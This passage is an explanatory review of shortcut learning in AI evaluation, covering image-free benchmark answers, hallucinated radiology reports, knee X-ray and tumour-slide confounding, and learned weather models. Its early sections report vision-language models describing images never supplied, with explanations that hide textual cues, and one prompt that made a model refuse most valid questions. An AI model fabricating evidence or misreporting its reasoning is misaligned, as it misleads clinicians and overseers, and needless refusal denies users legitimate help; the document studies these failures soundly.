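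Base rates are a simpler source of answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested a text-only version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on yes-or-no questions. In one set of 452 questions, every finding was present, so the right answer was always yes. The model scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. On 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, slightly worse than random guessing.

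Models may also have trained on the questions, since the benchmarks are public. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. They take this as a sign that models learn the patterns of particular datasets, and perhaps some leaked test questions, during training.

### Why asking a model to guess is a poor audit

People who build benchmarks often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. If it guesses right, they drop the question. Asadi and colleagues checked this method with GPT-5.1. Adding a notice that the image had been removed and a request for a best guess with reasons lowered the model's accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects, the model did worse in 23 and better in five when told to guess.

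They propose that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the visible content of the question. When the prompt implies that an image is present, it also draws on subtler patterns in the benchmark. This remains a conjecture, because they tested one model and did not examine its internal workings. Telling a model to guess might also just reduce its effort.

Whichever explanation is right, asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from text, so a benchmark that passes this check may still contain many textual clues to the answers. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, yet three of the frontier models answered 45% to 50% of its four-option questions correctly without images. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do without the image should remove it without telling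 the model and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Detailed reasoning about images that did not exist

An overseer may not be able to catch the problem by reading the model's explanation. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images they never supplied. On average, the models described visual details without sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

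GPT-5 wrote a full chest X-ray report without an X-ray, describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke in the left half of the brain from a scan that did not exist. When the researchers asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses skewed towards serious disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could send a healthy person for urgent treatment.

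The explanations gave no warning because they did not record how the model had reached its answer. On benchmark questions, the models rarely mentioned a cue in the wording or a base rate, and instead described an image that would have justified their answer. Even the text-only model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a prompt that cut the rate of answers given without the X-ray to 1.3%, but the model then also refused about 73% of valid questions about real images.

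### B-Clean and its cost

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean. It runs every model without images, removes each question that any model answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They applied it to three models and three benchmarks, and it removed 74% to 77% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before → after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before → after | Gemini 3 Pro, before → after |
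|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Second and third place changed hands on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, so giveaway questions can affect which model looks better.

However, much of the discarding may be due to luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions ($1-0.75^3$). With five options, it would be 49%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if no question contained any clue to its answer. Real models' guesses overlap, which lowers these figures, but it is still wrong to read the 74% to 77% as the share of questions that don't need an image.

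The surviving questions are also an odd sample, because all three models got them wrong when given only the text. Some are very hard, and in others the wording probably points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The fall from 61.5% therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score was undeserved. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean only supports comparisons among the models used in the cleaning.

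### Is the benchmark weak, or does the model ignore the image?

A high score without images shows that a model can answer the questions from text, but the model may still use an image when it has one, just as a student who could guess an exam answer from the question's wording may still read the passage. In the terms used for the hospital committee, the image can have little value on a benchmark even when a model relies on it heavily. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images.

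The objection is correct, but if a model can earn most of its benchmark score without the image, that score gives an overseer little reason to believe that the model can read X-rays. Finding out whether it does requires tests with an image present.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two openly available models while the models had the image. They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and a non-mirage if the model said it could not answer without it. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds with roughly 57% to 81% accuracy on closely matched questions, where guessing scores 50%. Classifiers that used the difference in activity with and without the image reached up to 98%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the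 labels came from the same comparison.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the text alone. When the text doesn't give enough information for that, the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from it. They base this on differences between benchmarks. Reading the question made one model more confident in the correct answer on MMMU-Pro but less confident on VQA-RAD, where mirages were also common. If they are right, removing questions whose text gives away the answer would address only the first cause. They present the idea as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed.

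Their labels also have a weakness. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) point out that a model may read an image properly and reach the answer it would have guessed anyway. They took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then blurred the images or added noise until the model did no better than always giving the same answer. It still answered 16% to 100% of these degraded cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, although it could decline.

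### Changing the image and keeping the question

Counterfactual tests address the objection more directly. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's and left the question unchanged. When the two patients differed on the finding being asked about, a model that had answered correctly should have changed its answer. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes every time, so it was ignoring the image. Three other vision-language models changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers.

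Much of the failure in the remaining half may come from difficulty in reading X-rays rather than from the wording of the questions. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that received only the image, and it flipped just 59.5%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two fully qualified radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

The newest models respond better than earlier ones when the image is missing altogether. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4. Given a plain grey image, none reported a disease and all asked for a better image. The instructions may explain part of this improvement, because they allowed that reply, whereas the benchmark prompts in the earlier study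 demanded an answer.

Gurram and colleagues then used software to erase a lesion, such as a polyp or tumour, and fill the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion, but they still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images where it had been erased. Some of those reports may be justified, because erasure can leave traces. Specialists judged only 20 of 36 sampled erasures to be free of the lesion. On those 20, the models still reported it 43% of the time.

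All nine models reported a lesion only when given a medical image, but their answers often did not depend on the part of the image that showed the lesion. An overseer who tested them only by removing the image would not discover this, because all nine would pass.

Training can increase that dependence, though not always in a useful way. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images of this kind, and it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions while still being right on 85% of images with lesions. But on new datasets it was right on only 48% of images with lesions, compared with 74% for Gemini 4. When given unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames, it was no better than the original model at telling the frame with a polyp from the one without.

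## Knee X-rays and tumour slides: new signals or borrowed ones

Even a model that depends on its image may not be using signs of disease. A medical image also reflects who the patient is, and where, when and how staff took it. This matters most when a network seems to detect something that specialists cannot see. One network, trained on knee X-rays, appeared to find physical causes of pain that the standard reading misses. Another team then used the same X-rays to predict whether people drink beer. Networks that read tumour slides pose a related problem, because they often detect one genetic marker by the visible signs of another.

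### Training on pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Radiologists usually rate knee osteoarthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from studies of white British patients in the 1950s. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since many people with low grades are in pain and many with obvious damage are not. In the United States, Black patients also report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, or from something inside it that the grade misses. The distinction affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy can only help with causes in the knee.

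The computer scientist Emma Pierson and her team tested these explanations in a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. The sample included 4,172 patients from five sites and 36,369 observations, each covering one knee at one visit. Patients rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

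The network was trained mainly to predict the pain score, but also to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record. The team hoped these extra tasks would steer it towards medically meaningful signs. In use, it received only the X-ray. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Adding the grade to the network's prediction made no statistically significant difference, though the grade had been used to train the network.

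To measure how much of the racial gap each measure explains, the team fitted the equation

$$\text{pain score}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{group}+\gamma\cdot\text{severity}+\text{error}.$$

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and "severity" is either the grade or the network's prediction. The size of $\beta$ is the gap that remains between Black patients and others whose knees look equally bad. The share explained is the percentage by which the gap shrinks when severity is added to the equation. The team did the same for income and education.

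| Pain gap, in points | No severity measure | Allowing for the grade | Allowing for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

Pierson's team also simulated a change in who might be considered for knee replacement. Under a rule that requires severe pain and a grade of at least 3, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. If an equally strict cut-off on the network's score replaced the grade, 22% would. The network would then help decide who is considered for surgery, but the study has no evidence on whether surgery would help the additional patients. The team called this part of the analysis speculative.

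### Beer and refried beans from the same knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a study in Scientific Reports in which they trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether someone avoids beer or refried beans, a deliberately absurd task. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, confirms that the images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection Pierson's team had used. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at more than 25,000.

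The networks had an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. They used ResNet-18, the same design as the pain network, which did not perform obviously better. If pain and predictions both followed bell curves, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain would correspond to an AUC of about 0.68 for separating the more painful half of knees from the less painful half. The strength of a prediction therefore can't show whether it comes from the knee.

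One way a network could infer a patient's diet from a knee X-ray is by recognising which clinic supplied it. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify the clinical centre behind each X-ray in this collection, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed considerably between centres. Earlier networks had recognised the source of chest X-rays too, but those images came from separate collections, whereas the knee X-rays came from a single coordinated study.

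Modest differences between clinics can produce scores like these. Suppose two clinics contribute equal numbers of patients, and 63% of patients avoid beans at one and 37% at the other. A network that could identify only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.63.

X-ray machines add further clues, because clinics use machines from different makers, which produce slightly different images. The patient's weight probably shows in a knee X-ray, and sex may too, and either could correlate with eating and drinking habits. The researchers found that networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. When they removed the differences between sites or manufacturers, the networks picked up other patterns instead. Dartmouth Health describes the attempts to eliminate such clues as only marginally successful. The clues overlap, so removing one leaves much of the same information in the others.

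### How to use an impossible prediction as a test

The beer experiment is a negative control, a method epidemiologists use to detect hidden bias. It can be applied to medical images.

1. Researchers choose an outcome that the image cannot plausibly reveal but that they have on record for the same patients. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, adds that the control has to share the confounders of the outcome they really care about, and that researchers should name the likely sources and direction of bias in advance.
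2. They train a network to predict this outcome, keeping the images, the preparation of the images, the network design and the division of patients the same as in the main study.
3. They score it on new patients. If nothing leaks, the AUC should be close to 0.5. A reliable excess measures leakage, which is information about the outcome that reaches the network by a route other than the one under study.
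4. They remove a suspected clue, for instance by comparing only patients from the same clinic, and train and score the network again. If the excess disappears, they have found the leak.
5. They make the same change in the main study. If the main result holds up while the control falls to 0.5, the clue was not what sustained it.

The size of the leak can differ between outcomes, so an overseer can't simply subtract the beer network's lead over guessing from the pain network's. Beer drinking may be more closely tied to sex or clinic than pain is. Hill's team similarly cautioned, according to Health Imaging, that a network's ability to learn a clue doesn't mean it uses that clue when trained for another task. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's pitfalls, warns that a suspicious control doesn't necessarily mean the main result is confounded, and that a control can look clean because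 biases happen to cancel out.

The same clue can be leakage for one outcome and legitimate evidence for another. Body weight isn't direct evidence of whether someone eats beans, but it loads the knee and may well contribute to pain.

### Does the pain result survive?

Pierson's team published before the beer study but had already checked for several of these leaks. To test whether the network was recognising clinics, they retrained it five times, each time leaving out one site and then testing it on that site. The retrained networks couldn't have learned how much pain is typical at the missing site. On average, they accounted for 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 14% for the original network and 10% for the grade. They also explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Recognising clinics therefore probably contributed little to the predictions.

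The team then adjusted for many other factors, including the site, the date of the visit, age, sex, body mass index, past injuries, smoking and drinking. The relationship between the network's score and pain weakened by about 18% but remained strong. The network also outperformed the grade within each band of body mass index. These checks rule out the simplest version of the beer problem, in which the prediction would come entirely from such differences between patients.

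Race is harder to deal with, because the main result is about a racial gap. A network that recognised only race would explain none of the gap, because the equation estimates $\gamma$ from differences among people in the same group, and within a group the network's score would be unrelated to pain. But a network that detected both race and knee damage could overstate how much of the gap the damage explains. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and knee damage accounts for 2 of them. If the network reads that damage correctly but also predicts 3 points more pain whenever a knee looks like a Black patient's, it will appear to explain 5 points, or 50% of the gap, when the correct figure is 20%.

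The network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately. It must therefore have used more than race, but it could still have used race in part. Better evidence comes from an experiment the team ran to see whether diverse training data helped. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn to associate their knees with higher pain scores. It still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, or by roughly 20%. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average.

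Pierson's team interpreted the difference between 2.3 and 4.9 as a benefit of diversity, since some painful changes may be more common in Black patients and a network needs examples of them to learn them. Race recognition would produce the same difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The figure of about 20% is therefore safer than the 43%, although it could still partly reflect clues, such as signs of low income, that are associated with pain among white patients too.

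A heatmap provides weaker support. The researchers covered small patches of the X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In their published example, covering the joint changed it most. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language of AI in medicine, notes that the refried-beans network also came with saliency maps, which were spurious. A bright patch on the joint can't show what the network detected there.

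A stricter test would compare each patient's two knees. Both appear on the same X-ray, so the clinic, machine, year, race, income and weight are the same for both. If the network could identify the more painful knee, none of those factors could explain the result. If it couldn't, its overall success would probably come from differences between people rather than between knees.

The result also needs testing outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, as Pierson's team acknowledged, but that is hard in this field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review, found that 32 of 33 studies had trained their networks on that same collection. The studies could agree partly because their networks rely on the same clues in the data.

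On present evidence, the network very probably detects something in the knee that the grade leaves out, though nobody on Pierson's team could say what. This evidence is enough to justify looking for the missing signs and doubting doctors who attribute pain to stress because the grade is low, but not to decide who gets a new knee.

### Tumour slides and the company a mutation keeps

In the knee study, the suspected clues were mostly features of the patient or the clinic. Networks that analyse tumour slides can also pick up misleading clues from the disease itself, because genetic changes in tumours tend to occur together.

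Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope, but they normally need a separate laboratory test to find out which mutations the tumour has. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the test's result from the slide alone, which would be cheaper and faster. In bowel cancer, two common targets are a mutation in the BRAF gene and microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* described prediction of both as having reached clinical-grade performance.

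MSI often changes how a tumour looks. The tumour may grow in solid sheets, produce mucus or fill with immune cells. BRAF mutations are common in tumours with MSI, so a network can predict them well from the visible signs of MSI.

MSI predicts a good response to drugs that release the immune system's brakes, while doctors treat tumours that have the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the BRAF protein, combined with other drugs. A network that confuses the two markers could therefore lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

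### Comparing patients who are alike

Stratification can reveal whether a network relies on a confounder. Researchers group patients who have the same value of the suspected confounder and score the network within each group. If the network was relying on the confounder, its advantage should disappear, because the confounder can't distinguish between patients in the same group.

The figures below are invented. They describe a network that detects only MSI, does so perfectly, and reports a BRAF mutation whenever MSI is present.

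| Patients | Number | With BRAF mutation | Mutations found | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 120 | 88% | 0.83 |
| With MSI | 200 | 120 | 120 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Without MSI | 800 | 40 | 0 | 95% | 0.50 |

The network has a respectable overall AUC of 0.83, but it does no better than chance within each group. Accuracy alone would hide this. Among patients without MSI, accuracy rises to 95% because mutations are rare and the network always predicts no mutation, missing all 40 mutations.

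Dawood (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, applied this approach to 8,221 patients. They had breast, bowel, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Networks that predicted BRAF did substantially worse among patients with the same MSI status, and networks that predicted MSI did worse among patients with the same BRAF status.

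The correspondence with the paper's reviewers gives exact figures for TP53, another gene often mutated in cancer, in endometrial tumours. The suspected confounder was grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. The team trained one network to predict only TP53 and another to predict several markers at once, then compared each network's AUC for all tumours with its AUC for high-grade tumours alone.

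| Network and test data | All tumours | High-grade only |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 only, original collection | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Several markers, original collection | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| TP53 only, new collection | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several markers, new collection | 0.74 | 0.60 |

In the original collection, both networks kept at least three quarters of their lead over chance, so grade can't have been their only source of information. In the new collection, where grade and TP53 mutations were related differently, the first network performed close to chance among high-grade tumours. Dawood attributes the fall between collections to that change. Other differences between the collections may also have contributed, and high-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart. A drop within a group is therefore a reason to suspect borrowing, but not proof that borrowing caused all of it.

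One reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the older networks in the first version of the study. The team then tested features from TITAN, a newer, large model trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports, and found that they did not solve the problem. The TP53 figures above come from those tests.

The grade is also useful as a simple baseline. The University of Warwick reports that for some markers the networks scored just over 80%, while the grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks added about five points.

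### Is the accompanying marker a confounder or part of the biology?

A separate group found a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained a network on slides from 731 patients with bowel cancer to predict many genetic changes at once. On 645 patients from other studies, its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among patients without MSI, AUCs for individual mutations were mostly between 0.60 and 0.70, so the network had learned a little about particular mutations. The estimate for BRAF is imprecise, since only 39 of those patients had the mutation.

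Gustav and colleagues also retrained the network without MSI as a prediction target. Its AUC for BRAF barely changed, falling from 0.83 to 0.82 in one group of patients. But the slides still contained signs of MSI, so the network could still have used them to predict BRAF.

They argue that the appearance associated with MSI is an integrated phenotype (a set of visible traits that several related genetic changes share) rather than a confounder. There is a good case for this, because BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur in the same tumours, whereas an X-ray's text marker has no biological connection with COVID-19. By the definitions used for the hospital committee, MSI can be a legitimate proxy for BRAF wherever that tendency holds.

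But a proxy fails in patients who have one marker without the other, as Gustav and colleagues found. Their network tended to give low BRAF scores to tumours with the mutation but without MSI, and high scores to tumours with MSI but without the mutation. Such errors may partly cancel out when a researcher estimates how common BRAF mutations are in a large population, but when a doctor is choosing a drug, they affect the patients for whom the distinction matters most.

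Dawood recommends that developers include enough patients in whom the markers vary independently, and report performance within groups as well as overall. Another reviewer of the paper had asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a direct test is available. The team agreed that networks should not replace the laboratory test and suggested using them to screen patients or decide whom to test first.

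A network used for screening needs the same check within groups. If a hospital used the invented network in the table to decide who gets the BRAF test, it would miss a quarter of the mutations, and all the missed ones would be in patients without MSI.

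## Weather, drug-binding and alloy models that leave out the physics

In physics and chemistry, researchers can often calculate how a model's output should change when its input changes, which nobody can do for a network that reads tumour slides. For example, a hurricane without water vapour should die out, and a drug molecule can't occupy space that other atoms already fill. This makes counterfactual tests easier to set up, and researchers have run them on weather models that contain no equations of motion and on chemistry models that predict how drugs attach to proteins. The weather models did well on most of the tests, but the chemistry models often failed despite excellent benchmark scores.

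### Forecasting without the equations of motion

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. A learned weather model is a neural network that has no equations for these laws and that developers have trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its recent state.

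*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts global weather and hurricanes.

1. The network receives two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each gives 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at several heights, for about a million points roughly 28 km apart.
2. From these, it produces a snapshot for six hours later.
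3. The new snapshot and the one before it become the next input. Sixty repetitions give a 15-day forecast.
4. The whole process runs at least 50 times, with small random changes to the network's parameters at every step, so each run gives a different plausible future. The share of runs in which hurricane winds reach a town is the estimated probability that they will.

If $X^t$ is the atmosphere after $t$ six-hour steps, the model treats the probability of a whole forecast as a product of single steps:

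$$p(X^{1},\dots,X^{T}\mid X^{0},X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p\big(X^{t}\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2}\big).$$

During training, the network has to minimise a penalty called the continuous ranked probability score. For one quantity at one place, with true value $y$ and two independent runs $Z$ and $Z'$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}|Z-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'| .$$

The first term penalises runs that land far from the truth. The second rewards differences between runs, so the network can't do best by producing the same averaged forecast every time. Earlier learned models tended to blur storms because developers trained them to minimise average error, which favours such forecasts.

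Physics still enters through the data. Weather stations, satellites and balloons don't measure the whole atmosphere, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps by combining their observations with a physics-based model. The resulting estimates, called analyses, provide both the training data and the two starting snapshots. The equations are therefore partly redundant as an input, because the data already reflect their consequences. But this depends on somebody still running the physics-based model.

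### Hurricane forecasts from coarse data

The model also lacks the fine grid that hurricane specialists thought essential for predicting a storm's strength. Large air currents steer a hurricane, so a global model with a fairly coarse grid can predict its path. But meteorologists believed that a hurricane's strength depended heavily on small-scale processes around its core, so forecasters used separate regional models with very fine grids to predict it. A 28 km grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's peak winds.

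Alet and colleagues got round this by also training on a database of nearly 5,000 past storms that records their positions, wind speeds and sizes. Alongside each snapshot, the network learned to produce a map of where storm centres are likely to be and how strong their winds are. These storm values do not affect the next snapshot, so a referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* called them a diagnostic output and objected to any suggestion that the model simulates a storm's core. Training on the storm records still improved the rest of the model, adding about six hours of useful warning to long-range forecasts of storms' paths.

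Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 after training it only on earlier years. Five days ahead, its average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and 335 km for GenCast, an earlier learned model. Three days ahead, its wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a fine-grid American hurricane model. It was also better at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Hits made up about half of its combined hits, misses and false alarms, compared with just under 30% for the other leading models.

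Live forecasts are a stricter test, because nobody can train a model on weather that hasn't happened yet. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, Google's model predicted storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than every other publicly available model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and one of Alet's co-authors, but Google publishes the forecasts as it makes them, so others can check his figures.

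The centre's forecasters compare many models, often by averaging them into a consensus, and write the official forecast themselves. In 2025 they began using the Google DeepMind model as one of these. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the centre predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. According to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*, the centre's own review found that its forecasts had performed exceptionally well that season.

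Alet and colleagues simulated adding their model to the centre's consensus. Errors in storms' paths fell by 28% on average, and errors in wind speed by 6%. At long range, the consensus of older models predicted wind speed better than the new model alone. The fine-grid models may therefore contain information that the coarse data lack. But averaging can also help because two models make different mistakes, so the improvement doesn't prove that the fine-grid models contain extra information.

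Fine detail is at least much less important than specialists had believed. Google DeepMind reports that a smaller version with a 111 km grid also performs well, and that it is still an open question why such coarse data suffice. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* independently supports this. ECMWF trained a second system to correct the storm strengths forecast by its own learned model, using the surrounding coarse weather. On 2025 storms kept out of training, the corrected forecasts were about as good as those of the leading systems. Coarse weather data therefore seem to contain a signal of storm strength that meteorologists undervalued and that remains useful in new seasons. This makes it look like a discovery rather than a shortcut, although nobody has identified it yet.

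### Does the simulated air behave like air?

Good forecasts alone don't show whether a learned model has captured how the atmosphere works or only which patterns usually follow which. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested this on Pangu-Weather, an early learned model trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. They took an artificial atmosphere unlike anything in the training data and added disturbances whose effects meteorologists already understood.

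That atmosphere was an average of many winters or summers, so it was smoother than any real day. Left alone, the model would have moved it towards ordinary weather. The researchers therefore calculated the change that one step of the model, $N$, would make to the average atmosphere $\bar{x}$, and subtracted it every time:

$$x(t+1)=N\big(x(t)\big)-\big[N(\bar{x})-\bar{x}\big]+f .$$

Here $f$ is any continuing disturbance, such as extra heat. If the atmosphere starts at $\bar{x}$ and $f$ is zero, it stays there, so any change must come from $f$.

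| Disturbance | What theory and observation predict | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating of part of the tropics | Winds converge near the heating, and waves spread towards the poles over several days | Both, with waves growing over 20 days |
| A dip in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific | A surface storm forms to the east, and others follow | Both, including small storms in the cold air behind the first |
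| Low pressure about 5.5 km up, with no wind | Air rushes inward, then the Earth's rotation turns it until it circles the low | Inward wind of 5 metres per second after one hour, turning to circle the low by about six hours |
| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic in summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it starts strong enough and has moist air | Growth only above a starting strength of about 5 hectopascals |

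Hurricanes get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Pangu-Weather has no equation for condensation, but when Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero in the last experiment, a disturbance that normally grew quickly soon died away. The effects of local disturbances also spread outward at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this.

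They concluded that the model encodes realistic physics, at least in these four situations. They judged the results mainly by whether the patterns looked right and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so a model could pass these tests and still get the size of an effect wrong.

Pangu-Weather failed a different test in 2023, when Tobias Selz and George Craig gave it starting conditions that differed by tiny amounts. In the real atmosphere, such differences should grow very fast at first. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead weather can be predicted. In the model, the differences grew far too slowly. When they were as large as the usual errors in the starting data, the model behaved much more like a physics-based one. The flaw therefore matters little for tomorrow's forecast, but a scientist who used the model to estimate the limit of predictability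 would get the wrong answer.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast a storm stronger than any it has trained on. Waiting for such a storm could take decades, so they removed strong storms from the training data instead. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. One version had all the data from 1979 to 2015, while another had no hurricanes of categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. Others lacked those hurricanes only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The team then tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

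All versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without any strong hurricanes could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. As with the rare warning sign in the hospital example, average accuracy did not reveal the problem. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean could still forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned about strong storms elsewhere.

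Sun's group found the same pattern in rainfall. GraphCast, another learned model, forecast Dubai's April 2024 storm eight days ahead, although the storm brought about twice as much rain as any in the region's training data. The group traced the forecast to comparable storms elsewhere in the training data and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. Learned models should therefore have much less trouble with a record for one city than with a record for the whole planet.

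Two other studies suggest that learned weather models are weaker on extreme or rare events. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2026 that ECMWF's physics-based model beat several learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate these events, and did worse the more an event exceeded the previous record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared Pangu-Weather with physics-based models on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storms' paths better overall but did worse on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

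Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. Two were also trained on the analyses that forecasters use every day, and they beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than they did globally. The storms they predicted still had about the same range of strengths as those in ERA5, the historical record that supplied most of their training data, which is coarse and makes strong storms look too weak.

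Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. The results do challenge it, but only for the kinds of storm in the training data, which included many strong hurricanes, the storms that Sun's group removed. The model's success shows that good records of strong storms can correct the tendency to underestimate them. It doesn't show how the model would perform on a storm beyond any in the records.

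Larger ensembles help with outcomes that are rare but not unprecedented. Suppose a storm has a 1 in 200 chance of a disastrous change of course. With 50 runs, the chance that at least one run includes the change is 22% ($1-0.995^{50}$). With the 1,000 runs that Google DeepMind now makes for each storm, it is over 99%. This helps only if the model gives the change roughly the right probability.

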